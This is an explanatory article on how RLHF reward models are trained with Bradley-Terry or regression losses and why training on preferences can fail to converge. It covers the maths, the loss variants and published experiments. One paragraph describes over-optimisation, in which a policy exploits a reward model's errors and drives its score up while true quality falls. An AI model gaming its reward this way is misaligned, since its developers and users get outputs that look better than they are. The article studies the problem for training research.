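# Regression and Bradley-Terry reward models in RLHF, and why training on pairwise preferences can fail to converge

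## How reward models are trained and used in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on judgements of its answers. Annotators, or another language model in their place, rate the answers or pick the better of two. Developers use those judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The method suits aims that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts how the method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained this way.

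A reward model can learn from numerical ratings, by regression, or from comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss function (the quantity that training minimizes). The score means something different in each case. Training on comparisons has produced many strong models, but it can also fail, sometimes in the reward model itself and sometimes only later, when the language model is trained to increase its score.

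### The pipeline

RLHF starts with a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. When Lambert gives the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with election trivia and facts about the calendar. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, teaches it to answer the question and stop. A prompt is the input, and a response is one complete answer to it. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

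In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for the later stages with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained the reward model on the contractors' rankings of several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model could score the policy's new responses.

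Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that it had not just learned the tastes of the labellers who trained it. InstructGPT also made things up less often on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, doing so 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3.

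Most of the parts were older. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had the reward model, the penalty for drifting and the reinforcement learning algorithm, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had applied the recipe to summaries of Reddit posts. Today's recipes add stages, in particular reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. These recipes can still include reward models. According to Lambert, the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined such checks with reward models for general preferences. Other methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

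### What a reward model is made of

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. At each token (a word or piece of a word) a language model computes a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Developers remove that layer and put in a linear one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the score as

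$$r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers the network computes from prompt x and response y, and η is a list of weights of the same length. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that length is 4,096. The 2019 recipe started the new layer from random weights. Training then adjusts the new layer and the rest of the network together.

In the standard recipe described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), developers use the reward model's output at the final token of a response as the score and discard the outputs at all earlier tokens. The whole response therefore gets one number, which doesn't show how each sentence affected it.

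### Two kinds of data and two losses

Lambert shows two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?": a single sentence of advice, and a formatted plan with headings and numbered steps. If an annotator rates the plan 4 out of 5 and the sentence 3, the result is two records, each with one response and its rating. If the annotator says only that the plan is better, the result is a single record that ranks the two responses but doesn't show whether they were good or poor, or how far apart they were.

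A regression reward model fits the ratings, usually by squared error. For a response with rating s the loss is

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

The Bradley-Terry loss needs a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. The sigmoid function σ turns it into the probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$, and the loss is small when that probability is high.

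Suppose that early in training the model scores the plan 2.0 and the sentence 1.5. Regression towards their targets of 4 and 3 gives squared errors of 4 and 2.25 and pushes both scores up. For Bradley-Terry, the sigmoid turns the reward gap of 0.5 into a probability of 0.62, which gives a loss of 0.47. This loss pushes the plan's score up and the sentence's score down.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes comparison labels as the typical data for training reward models, and lists demonstrations, ratings, critiques and free-text feedback as alternatives. Lambert notes in the chapter *Reward Modeling* that most developers reduce ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", discarding the size of the difference. A language model with suitable instructions can replace human annotators in picking the better response.

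### What "pairwise" refers to

The word "pairwise" can describe data, a loss or a model, which causes confusion because one of these can be pairwise without the others being so.

Pairwise data are comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. An annotator may choose between the responses directly, but developers can also derive comparisons from other data. If two responses have different ratings, the developer can keep only which one was rated higher. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so the InstructGPT rankings of four to nine responses gave 6 to 36 per prompt. In mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without collecting preferences.

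A pairwise loss, of which the Bradley-Terry loss is the main example, takes two scores at once, but the model scores each response separately. Lambert's sample code runs the network once on the prompt with the chosen response and once on the prompt with the rejected response, then subtracts one score from the other outside the network. After training, a Bradley-Terry reward model can therefore score a single response, as a regression reward model does.

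A direct comparison model reads both responses together and outputs which is better. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, use "pairwise" only for this kind of model and call a model that scores each response separately "pointwise". Their tables list the Skywork-Reward family of models as pointwise, even though its developers trained it by pairwise ranking on 26 million preference pairs. They list PairJudge RM, which takes in two solutions to a mathematics problem and picks one, as pairwise. A direct comparison model doesn't give a single response its own score, so reinforcement learning can't use it without an extra step.

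### The objective

With a reward model r in hand, the obvious next move is to train the policy π to maximise its average score. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that doing only this can make training unstable, and that the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The usual objective therefore includes a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

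Here D is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

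The reward for each response is in effect its score minus β times its log-ratio. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a set of experiments on preference training, used β = 0.05 for most of its runs. At that value, if the policy makes every token of a 200-token response about 10% more likely than the frozen copy did, the log-ratio is about 20 and the response loses about one point of reward.

The 2019 recipe either held β constant or adjusted it during training to reach a chosen level of divergence, while most current implementations hold it constant. Lambert also reports that many developers turn off the penalty when training reasoning models against answer checkers. They presumably do this because a checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

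### What a baseline does

Policy-gradient methods pursue this objective by sampling. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the update shifts the policy's parameters θ in the direction that changes the probability of that response:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A\,\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

A positive weight A makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The raw score is a poor choice for A. If the reward model scores everything between 4 and 7, training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones, and the useful signal is only in the small differences between large updates. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual score on that prompt. The result is called the advantage. A baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged, but it can make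 individual updates much less noisy.

The common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. REINFORCE is the plain policy-gradient method. Its leave-one-out version (RLOO) samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the average score of the others from each response's score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also samples a group, but it subtracts the whole group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the KL penalty, the advantages for four responses with scores of 7, 5, 4 and 4 are as follows.

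| Response | Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| D | 4 | −1.33 | −0.82 |

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, instead learns its baseline with a separate network, the value model, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Different tokens in one response can therefore have different advantages, whereas RLOO and GRPO use one advantage for the whole response. PPO also limits the size of each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to the update. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the value model, which saves a good deal of memory.

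### Three faults that go by "failing to converge"

Training converges, in the ordinary sense, when further steps hardly change the parameters. When people say RLHF training "does not converge", they can mean at least three problems, which occur in different parts of the process.

When a Bradley-Terry reward model is fit to preference data, before reinforcement learning begins, its parameters may never converge. Widening the reward gap on a correctly ordered pair always lowers the loss. If some setting of the parameters ranks every comparison correctly, the scores can therefore keep growing for as long as training runs, even if the ranking is already good. In practice, developers mostly train reward models for a single pass over the data, which Lambert says is to avoid overfitting.

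The policy's training may become unstable or stall. The reward model stays fixed at this stage in a standard run, so the problem comes from the size and noise of the updates and the scale and spread of the scores used to compute them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tried up to three passes over the prompts and found no gain after the first, and occasionally a run collapsed entirely. PPO worked well in the same experiments with reward models whose output ranges differed widely, so an unusual scale does not by itself ruin a run. A stall is harder to notice than a collapse. If all four responses in the table had scored 5, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

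The third fault is over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. The training curves look normal, and the score may rise and level off as expected, because the policy has settled on responses that the reward model overrates. The cause is error in the reward model, which matters most on responses unlike those in its training data. Better reward models appear to allow more optimisation before this happens. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models benefited from a lower β of 0.0325, while runs with smaller ones did not.

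Fixing one of these faults may not fix another. For example, rescaling the scores can stabilize the policy's updates, but a response that the reward model overrates will still rank first.

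## What the Bradley-Terry loss learns and what it leaves open

The Bradley-Terry loss comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors, such as sports teams, by the results of their matches. Each competitor i has a strength $u_i$, a positive number that nobody observes directly. The chance that i beats j is its share of their combined strength:

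$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{u_i}{u_i+u_j}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, a team three times as strong as its opponent wins 75% of the time. In RLHF, the competitors are two responses to a prompt, and the annotator's choice is the result of the match.

A network can output a negative number but a strength can't be negative, so the reward model's score stands for the logarithm of the strength, $r=\log u$. Putting $u=e^{r}$ into the formula and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

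$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Rewards are the logarithms of strengths, so the ratio of two strengths becomes a difference between two rewards. If annotators prefer one response to another 75% of the time, the first has three times the strength of the second, and the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

Maximum likelihood then picks the scores under which the collected labels are most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(gap) over its pairs. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the Bradley-Terry losses on the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the model does not imply that human values really are a single number.

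### Where the randomness comes from

The Bradley-Terry model predicts probabilities because the stronger response doesn't always win. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives its formula from one set of assumptions about annotators. Every response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each response and picks the one with the higher total. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first response with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the true scores. Under these assumptions, a 75% preference means that three quarters of annotators favour one response, while the other quarter may simply have different tastes. Gaussian biases lead instead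 to Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal distribution's cumulative curve in place of the sigmoid. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry, as a special case of a wider family of probabilistic reward models.

Data can also fit the model without any hidden quality score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if one process generates the preferred responses and another generates the rejected ones, independently of each other once the prompt is fixed. The matching score is

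$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two processes produce response y. A developer who pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's answers creates data of this kind. The score then records how much more often the strong model would write that response, so it rewards the strong model's mannerisms along with its good judgement.

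### How hard each pair pulls

Training changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss. With g for the reward gap,

$$\frac{dL_{\text{BT}}}{dg}=-\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

The size of the pull on a pair is therefore one minus the probability that the model gave to the label. At a gap of zero it is 0.5. At a gap of 4 in the right direction it is 0.018, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing. At a gap of 4 in the wrong direction it is 0.982, and it can't exceed 1 however wrong the model is.

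When labels conflict at a score gap of 4, one reversed label reduces the gap about as much as 55 correct labels increase it. For a pair with a 75% preference, the two effects balance when the predicted probability is also 75%, because 0.75 × 0.25 then equals 0.25 × 0.75. The gap settles at ln 3. If no label contradicts the ranking, nothing offsets the increase, so the gap grows without limit, as mentioned earlier.

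### What the scores leave undetermined

Add a prompt offset c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. The new gap is

$$r'(x,y_w)-r'(x,y_l)=r(x,y_w)+c(x)-r(x,y_l)-c(x)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

The loss depends on the scores only through this gap, so the shift doesn't change the loss on any pair. It also preserves the ranking within each prompt, because the scores of all responses to that prompt move by the same amount. This holds for any function c, however much its values vary between prompts.

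A Bradley-Terry score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. If an answer about sleep scores 6 and an answer about tax scores 2, we can't conclude that the first is better. The loss doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, which depends instead on the network's starting weights and how it generalises. Even for the same prompt, scores are comparable only if a chain of comparisons links the responses. If annotators compare response A with B and response C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, raising the scores of A and B by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

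Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the loss, so the data determine a reward scale, which depends on how noisy the labels appear. If annotators prefer one response with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. If 95% of annotators prefer an answer to an otherwise identical one that misspells a name, the gap is 2.94. If one essay is far more original than another but tastes differ and only 60% prefer it, the gap is 0.41, about a seventh as large, although the difference in quality may be much greater.

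The annotators' reliability has a similar effect. Let Δ be the true difference in quality, and suppose annotators pick the better response with probability σ(qΔ), where q is their reliability. The best-fitting gap is then qΔ. A true difference of 1 gives a gap of 0.5 when q is 0.5 and a gap of 10 when q is 10, and the comparisons alone can't separate the two factors. A large gap means high confidence in the order, but it suggests a large difference in quality only to the extent that annotators find large differences easier to see.

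Most datasets have only one label per pair, so even the confidence is hard to learn. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that a reward model can learn preference strength from such data only by generalising between comparisons. If annotators label many similar pairs the same way, the model widens the reward gap in all of them.

### When no single score fits

The model gives each response one number, and numbers can't go round in a circle. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each preference on its own calls for a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the three gaps should add up to 2.54. But for any scores at all,

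$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle.

Developers will fit the model anyway. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. The average loss on one pair, as a function of its gap, is

$$f(g)=-0.7\log\sigma(g)-0.3\log\sigma(-g)$$

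This function is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere), so when three gaps must add up to zero, the sum of f over them is smallest when all three are zero. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is 0.693 per comparison, whereas the true probabilities would give 0.611. The difference of 0.082 is the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and those that the scores imply. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry loss equals this divergence plus a constant, so training finds the closest set of probabilities that a single score can express.

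That average gives more weight to the pairs that annotators compared more often. If they compared A and B far more often than the other two pairs, the fit matches that preference almost exactly and puts C between them, giving the order A, C, B. This order contradicts the majority on both B against C and C against A. If annotators had compared a different pair most often, the winner would have been different.

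Annotators can produce a cycle as a group even when each is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A single person can also produce a cycle if a different attribute decides each comparison, which is the explanation given in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). The same work cites a proof that identifying the types of annotator behind the labels requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairs. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) lists documented cycles in animal dominance hierarchies, competitive games and human judgements. It also warns that ignoring cycles does the most damage when the data record only wins and losses, as RLHF labels usually do. These examples don't show how common cycles are in preferences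 about language model responses.

Preference data can mislead a reward model even when it contains no cycles. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators whose choices depend partly on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. If the default is consistent, the Bradley-Terry model can fit these choices perfectly, but the score it learns reflects the default as well as quality. The model then ranks the worse response first whenever the default outweighs the difference in quality that the annotators noticed.

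### Using the stated strength of a preference

Some annotators record how much better the preferred response is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked for "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and coded the answer as a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. They tested two ways of putting m into the loss. Touvron and colleagues had introduced the margin loss in 2023, and the scaled loss was new:

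$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(g-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(g)$$

The differences are easiest to see on a pair that an annotator marked "much better", so that m = 3.

| Loss | Value at gap 1 | Pull at gap 1 | Pull at gap 4 | Pull at gap −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Margin | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.999 |
| Scaled | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.054 | 2.946 |

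Under the margin loss, the gap on this pair has to reach 4 before the loss falls to 0.313, the value the regular loss gives at a gap of 1. A "slightly better" pair needs a gap of only 2. The margin therefore ties the reward scale to the annotators' scale, with one step in preference strength worth one unit of score. The steps may not be equal, though, and one unit may not be the right size for them.

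The scaled loss sets no such target. It has the same effect as repeating the pair m times in the dataset, so the model learns more from strong preferences and is penalized more for getting them wrong. Suppose that, over three nearly identical pairs, two annotators call the first kind of response slightly worse and one calls it much better. With the regular loss, each preference counts once, so the first kind loses two to one and the gap settles at −0.69. With the scaled loss, the strong preference counts three times, so the first kind wins three to two and the gap settles at +0.41. That reversal is an improvement only if one strong opinion should outweigh two weak ones. In experiments that a later section describes, Wang and colleagues compared three losses and got their most accurate reward models with the scaled one.

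Both variants rely on annotators stating the strength of their preferences consistently. Kaufmann and colleagues instead infer strength from signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when the preference is clear. Because annotators differ in speed, the method uses only the order of response times within each annotator's work, and trains the model to give larger reward gaps to the faster decisions. In tests on synthetic data with simulated response times, it matched the regular Bradley-Terry loss with 61 to 83% of the data.

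### Whether the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton question whether a reward model needs accurate gaps at all, starting from how few comparisons it has for each response. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, the classical method was applied to 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A typical preference dataset uses each response in only one comparison, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating N separate strengths from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

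Reward models work despite this because the network computes the score from features of the text. A comparison between two responses therefore also changes the scores of similar ones, and responses that nobody has compared still get scores. By 1973, statisticians had extended the Bradley-Terry model to scores that are linear in the features. Sun and colleagues prove a convergence result for neural networks. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed embedding (the list of numbers a language model computes from the text) and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, as the number of comparisons n grows, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones and the scores approach the true reward up to an added constant.

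The theorem promises little about speed. Its error bound shrinks with n roughly as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s+d}}$$

where d is the length of the embedding, s measures how smooth the reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, is higher when near-certain preferences are rare. With s = 2, α = 1 and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, doubling the data reduces this factor by less than a tenth of one percent. Real reward models learn much faster than that, presumably because only a few directions in the embedding matter for quality.

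Reward gaps are harder to estimate when the preference probability p is close to 0 or 1. A small error in p becomes an error in the gap about 1/(p(1−p)) times as large. That factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 100 when p is 0.99. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should pair responses of fairly similar quality.

They mainly argue that these errors in the gaps often don't matter. For example, best-of-N sampling generates N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Applying any strictly increasing transformation to the scores leaves that choice unchanged. The scores therefore only need to rank truly better responses higher, a requirement they call order consistency. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss is one way to meet it, but this also involves fitting the probabilities, which may be harder than necessary.

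They support this with a proof that a model which agrees with noisy labels will tend to agree with the true order, but the bound is loose. If the model matches 99.75% of the labels and annotators are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair, it guarantees the correct order on only 75% of pairs.

Some uses of a reward model also require more than the order of responses. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally disastrous. Ranking the three outcomes doesn't determine which action is better on average. Reinforcement learning involves choices of this kind because it maximises an average score over the responses a policy might give, and the sizes of the gaps between scores affect its updates.

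### A plain classifier in place of Bradley-Terry

If only the order matters, a simpler method may be enough. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, labeling the preferred response "win" and the rejected one "lose". They train a classifier to predict the label from a single prompt and response, and use its logit, the log-odds of a win, as the reward. Developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees.

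If the data follow the Bradley-Terry model, the logit is at least the true score minus a constant. This bound alone doesn't prove that the logits rank responses correctly, but within a prompt they do if all the responses face opponents from the same pool. A response with a higher true score is then more likely to beat each opponent, and so more likely to win overall. Across prompts the ranking can be wrong, since a mediocre answer may win often against weak opponents.

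Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They sampled responses from six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) on prompts from Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" datasets. An existing reward model supplied the true scores. The preference labels were based on these scores, with deliberate errors that were more common on close pairs. The error rate ranged from 5 to 38%, and the training sets from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The reward models being tested were small networks or boosted decision trees on top of fixed embeddings. For each test prompt, the researchers took the response that the reward model scored highest out of 500 and measured success by its true score.

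The classifiers generally did better. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more as errors increased. At the default noise level, the classifiers led for every size of training set. The simulated annotators made errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so a failure of its assumptions can't explain the result. All runs used the same untuned training settings, and nobody trained a policy on the rewards. The finding may not apply to the standard method, which trains the whole language model along with the scoring layer.

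In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The gain was largest when the two responses to one prompt were similar in quality, because annotators mislabel similar responses more often. If the product of q and the standard deviation of the true scores is 1, annotators label only about 67% of random same-prompt pairs correctly, and if it is 2, they label 78% correctly. Pairs from different prompts tend to be further apart in quality, so more of their labels are correct. According to the theory, close pairs are still better for estimating the size of the gap between two responses, rather than which one is better.

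Comparing answers to different prompts would also fix the prompt offsets relative to one another. Human annotators, though, would have to decide whether a good answer about sleep is better than a good answer about tax. The simulated annotator had a score for each answer, but if it had itself learned from same-prompt comparisons, its training data would not have determined the difference between those scores.

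The conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), was an oral presentation at ICLR. Sun later co-wrote a survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), which repeats the claim that classifiers can preserve the order of responses and outperform Bradley-Terry models when labels are noisy.

*ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses a classifier to guide a language model's search through possible lines of reasoning, restates the inequality and then concludes that logits and Bradley-Terry rewards differ only by a constant, which the proof does not show. Suppose each response is compared equally often with opponents whose true scores are 0 and 4. A response with a true score of 2 wins half the time and has a logit of 0, while one with a true score of 6 wins 94% of the time and has a logit of 2.74. The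 classifier ranks the two responses correctly, but their logits differ by only 2.74 when their true scores differ by 4.

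## What regression on ratings learns and what it assumes

People rate the same response differently, so a regression reward model can't match every rating with a single score. The score that minimizes squared error is the average rating.

To see why, let m be the average rating of response y to prompt x over everyone who might rate it, and let V be the variance of those ratings. The expected loss for a score r is then

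$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-s)^2\mid x,y\big]=(r-m)^2+V$$

The score doesn't affect V, so the loss is lowest when r equals the average rating m. If 60% of raters give an answer 4 and 40% give it 1, the best score is 2.8. Averaging hides disagreement, because an answer that half the raters score 4 and half score 0 gets the same 2 as an answer that everyone scores 2. Mistakes also shift the average, so adding one careless 0 to nine 4s lowers the target from 4 to 3.6. Most answers have only a few ratings, so the network estimates the average by generalising from similar answers.

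*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) treats each rating as the true reward plus noise that averages to zero. Under that assumption, noisier raters make the target harder to estimate but don't change it. In the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, less reliable annotators shrink the best-fitting reward gap.

### From SteerLM to ArmoRM

SteerLM, an alternative to RLHF from 2023, trains a language model to write responses with requested attributes, such as high correctness and low verbosity. It needs a second model to label the training responses with those attributes. The original version used a language model for this, but *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used a regression model instead and found that this worked better.

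About 200 people rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall judgement. Correctness means including the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means clear and consistent expression. Complexity is the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity is the amount of detail. The regression model has a separate linear output for each attribute, and all the outputs use the same features from the network.

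Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the five outputs and used them on larger base models with better data. They argue that a separate verbosity output helps the model tell length from quality, which a model trained only on comparisons can confuse. Reinforcement learning needs one number, so they combined three of the outputs:

$$\text{goodness}=0.65\,\text{helpfulness}+0.8\,\text{correctness}+0.45\,\text{coherence}$$

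They chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, so RewardBench is a less independent test of the combined score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues avoided choosing weights by training on helpfulness alone, and accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 92.4 to 93.0%.

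Fixed weights work poorly when the importance of each quality depends on the prompt. Suppose a direct answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. Weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety give the answer 3.4 and the refusal 1.6, which is sensible for a mathematics question. For a request to build a weapon, the weights should be reversed.

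ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, chooses the weights for each prompt. Its linear layer predicts ratings on 19 objectives from eight datasets. A small gating network reads the features of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Most of the objectives rise with verbosity, so a weighted sum would favour long answers. The developers therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each objective, just large enough to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. The final score is

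$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the weight of objective i and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the verbosity correction.

Only the middle stage of ArmoRM is a regression model. The developers froze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model to supply its features, and they trained the gating network with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the existing Bradley-Terry model, but the extra preference data may account for some of that gain.

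The final score is also no longer in rating units. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward model internals, reports average gaps between better and worse responses of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, compared with 4 to 10 for a Skywork model trained on comparisons. ArmoRM's gaps are probably smaller because the gating network's loss multiplies every score by a learned factor that starts at 100. If the factor stayed near 100, the gaps would be 2 to 10 inside the loss, so training would not need large gaps in the raw score.

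### Regression models in 2025 and 2026

These designs date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers still use the released models as points of comparison. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested 16 trained reward models. Ten had learned from comparisons alone, and only three, including ArmoRM, from ratings by ordinary regression. Two combined the Bradley-Terry loss with regression on HelpSteer2's attributes, and one used an ordinal loss, described below. This fits recent work, which mostly treats regression as one part of a larger model, though the selection isn't a survey of what developers use.

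Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put a Bradley-Terry output and several regression outputs on the same network. They combine the two methods because careful human ratings are expensive, so datasets of them stay small, and models trained only on ratings often score responses less accurately than models trained on large preference datasets. The two kinds of output can learn from different prompts and responses, so a small set of ratings can supplement a large set of comparisons.

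### A zero, a unit and a usual range

A Bradley-Terry reward model can add any prompt offset to its scores without changing its loss. A regression model can't. For n responses to one prompt, let $e_j=r_j-s_j$ be the error on response j and $\bar e$ the average error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}$$

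A prompt offset shifts every error by the same amount, so it leaves the first part unchanged. The second part is the squared difference between the prompt's average score and its average rating, which is zero when the two are equal.

The two answers about sleep from earlier have ratings of 4 and 3 and early scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The errors are −2 and −1.5, so the average squared error is 3.125. Only 0.0625 of this comes from the error in the gap between the two scores. The other 3.0625, nearly all the loss, comes from the scores being too low on average, which the Bradley-Terry loss would ignore.

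The ratings therefore set the zero point and unit of the scores. On the HelpSteer2 helpfulness scale, 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful, so a predicted 3.8 means close to perfectly helpful, even without another response for comparison. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al.) reports that regression scores typically stay between 0 and 4, and recommends regression models for filtering training data, where a developer might keep every response that scores above 3. By contrast, the scores of the paper's best Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench ranged from −33.50 to 2.654.

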